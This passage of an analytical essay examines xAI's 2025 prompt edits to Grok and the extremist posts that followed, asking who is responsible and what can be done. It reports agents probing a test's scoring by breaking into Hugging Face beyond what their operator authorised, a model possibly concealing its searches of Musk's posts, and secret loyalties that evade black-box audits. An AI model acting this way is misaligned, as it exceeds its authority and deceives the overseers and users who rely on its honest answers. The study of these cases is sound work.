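xAI never said who made the May edit, and if Musk ordered it, it was deliberate steering too. PC Gamer's *Someone flipped a switch on Elon Musk's Grok AI* noted the omission and quoted a warning that it is "awfully easy" for the people in charge of such algorithms to manipulate the truth they give. Zvi thought that three escalating incidents were "enemy action", in other words that they were too many to be chance. The direction of the changes gives him some support. The February line protected Musk and Trump, the May replies concerned a claim Musk had promoted, and the July lines matched his complaints. Random mistakes would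 probably have been more varied.

But employees who know what their boss thinks can make such changes without an order from him. Platformer also pointed out that Grok's answers often contradicted Musk's views, for example on immigration and transgender issues, so any attempt by him to direct all its political answers was not working well.

Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) argues that Musk deliberately steered Grok. A user had complained that the latest Grok accepted that human activity drives climate change, that the police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that right-wing extremists commit more political violence than left-wing groups. Musk replied with a facepalm emoji and his complaint about the "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". Techdirt took this as an admission that he was trying to make Grok reject facts. The reply shows that Musk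 was working on Grok's politics himself, but it is poor evidence that he wanted Grok to praise Hitler, because he named that as one of the two results he was trying to avoid.

The July update seems to have restored old instructions by accident, but someone at xAI had once written that Grok should not be afraid to offend people, presumably intending Grok to follow that instruction.

User provocation can also lead a chatbot to post extremist content. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users fed it racist remarks and got it to repeat some of them on request. Microsoft had not changed Tay's instructions that day, but it had released a bot that hostile users could easily manipulate. Some of Grok's posts on 8 July resemble Tay's, such as a "Heil Hitler" that a user had requested. But on 14 May users were asking about unrelated subjects such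 as baseball and cats, and in July Grok's replies in Polish stayed neutral under provocation until the night of the update.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Those agents went beyond what their operator had authorised, whereas the @grok bot was doing its normal job of posting replies, and the problem was what it wrote in them.

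### Whether following instructions clears the model

In its July apology, xAI blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying language model, The Decoder reported. This explanation could support a broader defence of AI models, which is that they are trained to follow their system prompts and Grok followed a bad one. The private Grok, which ran without the faulty text, reportedly behaved normally. On this view, the incidents are evidence about xAI's management, not evidence against AI models.

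The defence is fairly convincing for the May posts. xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response, and four of the five models in the health experiment always followed a comparable instruction. Grok seems to have been less compliant than those four, since it told one user that the "white genocide" claim was a myth.

The spreadsheet comparison works less well for July. A spreadsheet adds nothing to the figures people enter, but Grok added Jews, Hitler and camps, which none of the restored lines mentioned. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and that their initial training uses unfiltered text from the internet. He thought the prompt changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. He was speaking before xAI revealed the restored lines, but his point applies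 to them too, because they told Grok how to respond and the content came from its training.

Users of Grok get the model together with its prompt, its search tools and any filters xAI has installed. The deployment record covers all of these, while the defence is also limited to the model. Airline accident statistics include crashes caused by bad maintenance, even when the aircraft's design was sound. Investigators separate the two causes to decide what to repair, but passengers need both counted to know how safe it is to fly. The Grok incidents therefore count fully against the claim that companies run AI assistants reliably, and partly against the model xAI trained.

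The incidents are much weaker evidence that models pursue aims of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, called the affair a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. In a post that Zvi quotes, he wrote that if anyone had predicted in 2005 that a company could do this by accident, he would have accused them of exaggerating their pessimism. James Medlock replied that it looked to him like a success at alignment, "given Elon's posts".

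Musk's complaint supports Yudkowsky more than Medlock. Musk wanted a version of Grok between two unacceptable ones and couldn't reliably get it. That is an alignment failure in a modest sense, which doesn't require the model to have had a hidden purpose.

### Whether an assistant should refuse its own operator

One answer to the defence is that a safe assistant would have refused such instructions. Refusal matters most when the steering is deliberate, because if the owner, the reviewers and the engineers all accept a change, the model's refusal may be the last thing that can stop it.

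*Make The Prompt Public*, by superintelligence forecasters at the AI Futures Project, contrasts two rules for a powerful AI. The first is to always follow the chief executive's orders, even against its usual ethics. The second is to follow the company's business decisions only when they go through normal procedures and are neither unethical nor illegal.

The second rule is clearly better, but the part about procedures would not have helped Grok. The model receives its system prompt as text, so it cannot tell an approved line from one added without approval. Software could check for proof of approval before sending the prompt, but then the software would be refusing, not the model. The model can only judge what the instructions ask for, and that is harder than it seems.

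| Instruction | Why a model might refuse | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| February: ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spread misinformation | It hides criticism of the company's owner from people who ask about it | Operators often exclude sources for good reasons |
| May, in the version Grok produced: treat "white genocide" as real, even in unrelated answers | It presents a false claim as fact | The same text tells Grok to acknowledge complexity and not to support violence |
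| July: don't fear offending people, match the tone of the thread, be engaging | Nothing in the wording is harmful | The harm appears only in certain threads |

The February instruction should have been the easiest to question. VentureBeat contrasted it with Grok 3's apparent willingness to discuss dangerous subjects, including how to make weapons of mass destruction. The July instructions contained nothing for a model to refuse in advance. Grok needed a limit on its replies that no style instruction could remove, so that it would write rudely if told to but still wouldn't recommend camps. Such a limit is also easier to test than a general duty to judge the operator.

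Refusing an operator's instructions is sometimes a mistake. An operator may want a character in a history game to talk like a Nazi, which is quite different from a bot praising Hitler under its own name. A model that rejects whatever it believes to be false could also reject the truth. If its training data ends before an election, an operator's correct statement that a new president has taken office will look false to it.

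A further problem at xAI was that the operator also trained the model, so an owner who disliked its refusals could have them trained away. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies publish the model spec, the document that lists the values they try to train into a model, and that the law protect employees who report a secret spec. A company that lied about its spec could face charges of securities fraud. The group also hopes that a well-aligned superintelligence would refuse if a chief executive gained control of it and tried to change the spec. The legal protection is the firmer proposal because it needs only one employee to come forward, while a refusal would depend on the training having worked, which outsiders would be unsure about.

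A model that refuses only some of the time offers limited protection. Even Claude, the most resistant model in the health experiment, gave false answers 8 times out of 20. At that rate, a bot that answers thousands of people an hour would post a great deal of false material.

### One edit, thousands of replies

If a line in an AI assistant's instructions spoils one reply, it can spoil every similar reply until somebody removes it, whereas human support workers would react to a bad memo in different ways. Some would ignore it, some would misunderstand it, and a few would probably report it to the press. Because the assistant reacts more uniformly, its failures come in bursts that a yearly average hides.

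The July update was live for 16 hours, or 0.18 per cent of a year. If 1 per cent of Grok's replies in that time were extremist, none were during the rest of the year, and traffic was even, the average for the year would be about 2 extremist replies in 100,000, which would make Grok seem reliable. The 1 per cent is an assumption, because only xAI could know the real figure.

At the rate that Mei and colleagues measured in August 2025, Grok would write about 420,000 replies in 16 hours, and 1 per cent of those would be 4,200. Spread over a year, 4,200 replies would come to 11 or 12 a day, mostly in unrelated threads and for unrelated reasons. In July they would have appeared within a single day, when users could see the earlier posts and ask for more.

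The assumed 1 per cent is plausible. The Senate letter reported that Grok used a neo-Nazi phrase at least a hundred times in one hour. That would be about 0.4 per cent of an hour's replies at the August rate, although traffic in July may have been different.

The yearly average rate of extremist replies also depends on how fast the operator reacts. With the same model and instructions, the fault would have produced 0.1 extremist replies per 100,000 for the year if xAI had switched the bot off after an hour, and 19 if it had waited a week. Comparisons of assistants therefore need the rate in the worst hour and the length of each failure as well as the average. Tests of the bot on 6 July could not have predicted the burst, because the old instructions were not yet in its input.

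### Tampering that nobody notices

People noticed the May edit because Grok was answering in public and brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A more careful change, of the kind Guzdial described to 404 Media, would have slanted answers about farm murders with no obvious sign that anything was wrong, while leaving answers about subjects such as baseball normal. In a private chat, other users would not have seen the answers.

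Google had a similar experience in 2024. AI Futures Project recalls that Gemini's image generator had a hidden instruction to specify different genders and ethnicities whenever it depicted people, and not to reveal this. It produced pictures of Black and brown Vikings, American Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers. Users noticed because the pictures were absurd. If the instruction had affected only pictures of modern offices, it might never have made the news.

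xAI's February edit was closer to going unnoticed. It affected answers on a narrow subject, and its effect was to leave something out, which is harder to see than an irrelevant paragraph. It came to light only because a user who asked about that subject also told Grok to print its instructions. AI Futures Project considers this edit potentially more sinister than the comical one in May. It imagines a later Grok that guides users towards pro-Musk opinions in ways that seem natural and are hard to pin down.

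Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that exists when someone has caused a model, intentionally and without disclosure, to advance a particular actor's interests. The February edit to Grok roughly fits this definition, although it was in the prompt rather than the model weights and lasted only until users found it. The lines added to the prompt on 6 July don't fit, because xAI published them.

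The research describes secret loyalties on two scales. The trigger can range from a narrow condition to a continuous assessment of the situation, and the action can range from one fixed response to whatever the model predicts will help. In February, Grok had a narrow trigger and a fixed action. A model that determined for itself when and how to act would be far more worrying. It might, for example, detect that an investor is undecided and describe the owner's companies a little more favourably, while giving everyone else honest answers.

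Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that people can already train open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to have secret loyalties that go undetected in black-box audits. In these audits, testers see only the model's answers. The altered prompt that testers could detect in *Don't Change My View* promoted a whole worldview, which affects many answers. A loyalty that appears only under rare conditions gives testers much less to find. Kwon and colleagues think that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with openly declared loyalties, but that hidden ones require technical solutions.

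Their paper also mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which matches Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts. In the statement that Willison preserved, xAI attributed the searches to the model's own reasoning, so they wouldn't be a secret loyalty by Forethought's definition, though the result for the user could be much the same. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thought that Grok had tried to hide the search, and Techdirt called this deliberate deception. But a model can leave a step out of its answer without being told to, so his observation doesn't establish what xAI intended.

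The deployment record is misleading because it contains mostly crude tampering, which is the kind users catch. This makes tampering look clumsy and self-defeating. The absence of known subtle cases is weak evidence that there were none. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering any one case of subtle tampering. If there had been ten such cases, there would be a 60 per cent chance that nobody had found any of them.

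This doesn't show that such cases exist, and subtle steering is also harder to carry out. roon, quoted by Zvi, thought that properly giving a model a different political outlook would take great care and, to start, thousands of examples of tasteful answers to sensitive questions. That work involves more people and documents than a prompt edit, so there are more ways for it to leak. AI Futures Project adds that weeks or months of training are a poor fit for an impulsive chief executive. A patient company could still steer a model this way, and publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

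### Oracles and the people who control them

Researchers worried about who controls a question-answering machine long before Grok. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper examines whether this restriction could make a superintelligent system safe, and finds that even an oracle presents considerable difficulties. One fear was that the oracle would trick or persuade its operators into giving it more control.

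Armstrong also mentions the opposite danger. In *Risks and mitigation strategies* he accepts that owners could use oracles "in selfish or destructive ways", then turns to whether the oracle itself is a threat. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly says that an oracle that works as intended might still be misused. Bostrom compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which act independently. He doubts that the three are easy to rank by safety, partly because of the danger of depending on a single human.

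Clay Farris Naff, a science writer in the reading group, feared that an aggressive person in charge of a superintelligence would probably become a dictator, so he wanted an AI that could refuse "a genocidal command". Another member suggested requiring several people to act together, as in a nuclear launch. xAI had a modest version of that safeguard, a rule that a second person must approve prompt changes, but the company said somebody got around it in May.

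The Grok cases support the concern about controllers in one respect. The @grok bot mostly just answered questions, and whoever controlled a few lines of text could change what it told the public within minutes. Work on oracle AI has focused mainly on control by owners, but in February, according to xAI, an employee changed the text without asking anyone.

The comparison fails in other respects. The selfish owner in Armstrong's scenario uses the oracle himself and becomes more dangerous as its answers improve. On X, other people asked Grok the questions, and the changes made its answers worse. Grok was also not superintelligent, so users could see that it was wrong and check its claims elsewhere, including with competing assistants. And xAI had not confined Grok, which could search the web and post on a network with millions of users.

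*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can increase the influence of those who control it while behaving exactly as they intend, but argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from such concentrated power has to explain how it becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The crude changes of May and July were corrected within a day. Correction worked less well against deliberate steering, because xAI allowed politically incorrect answers again on 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it.

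Correction fails in some of AI Futures Project's war games. A government tries to seize control of AI companies, and the companies' highly persuasive AI systems engineer a scandal that brings the government down. The outcome can depend on whose orders the model spec puts first. Grok's posts support the narrower claim that companies should decide and publish in advance who may give an AI orders and which orders it should refuse. The posts were clumsy, and they are no evidence that the persuasive systems in these imagined scenarios will exist.

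### The case for reassurance

The fairest defence of the 2025 record is that outsiders caught the worst failures quickly and xAI stopped them within a day. Neither episode is known to have caused physical injury. Andrew Critch, whom Zvi quotes, called it good news that the "MechaHitler" posts had appeared on a platform where anyone could search for them. He described Grok as in some ways "the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet". Zvi condemned almost everything else about the episode but agreed it was excellent that it had happened in the open.

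Critch was right about the public bot, which thousands of people were testing in ways no laboratory would have thought of. But xAI deleted many of the posts, so those were not searchable for long, and the public does not see private chats.

The amount of harm the posts did is harder to know. Mei and colleagues' low view counts suggest that many of Grok's worst answers reached few people before screenshots spread them. But physical injury is a narrow measure of harm. Will Stancil had to read invented scenes of his own rape, and people who came to believe in a "white genocide" because of a reply would have had no reason to report it.

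Another reason the incidents caused no physical harm is that the bot could do little more than post, and xAI could delete the posts. If an assistant that makes payments or changes medical records ran on the wrong instructions for 16 hours, switching it off would not undo the payments or changes it had already made.
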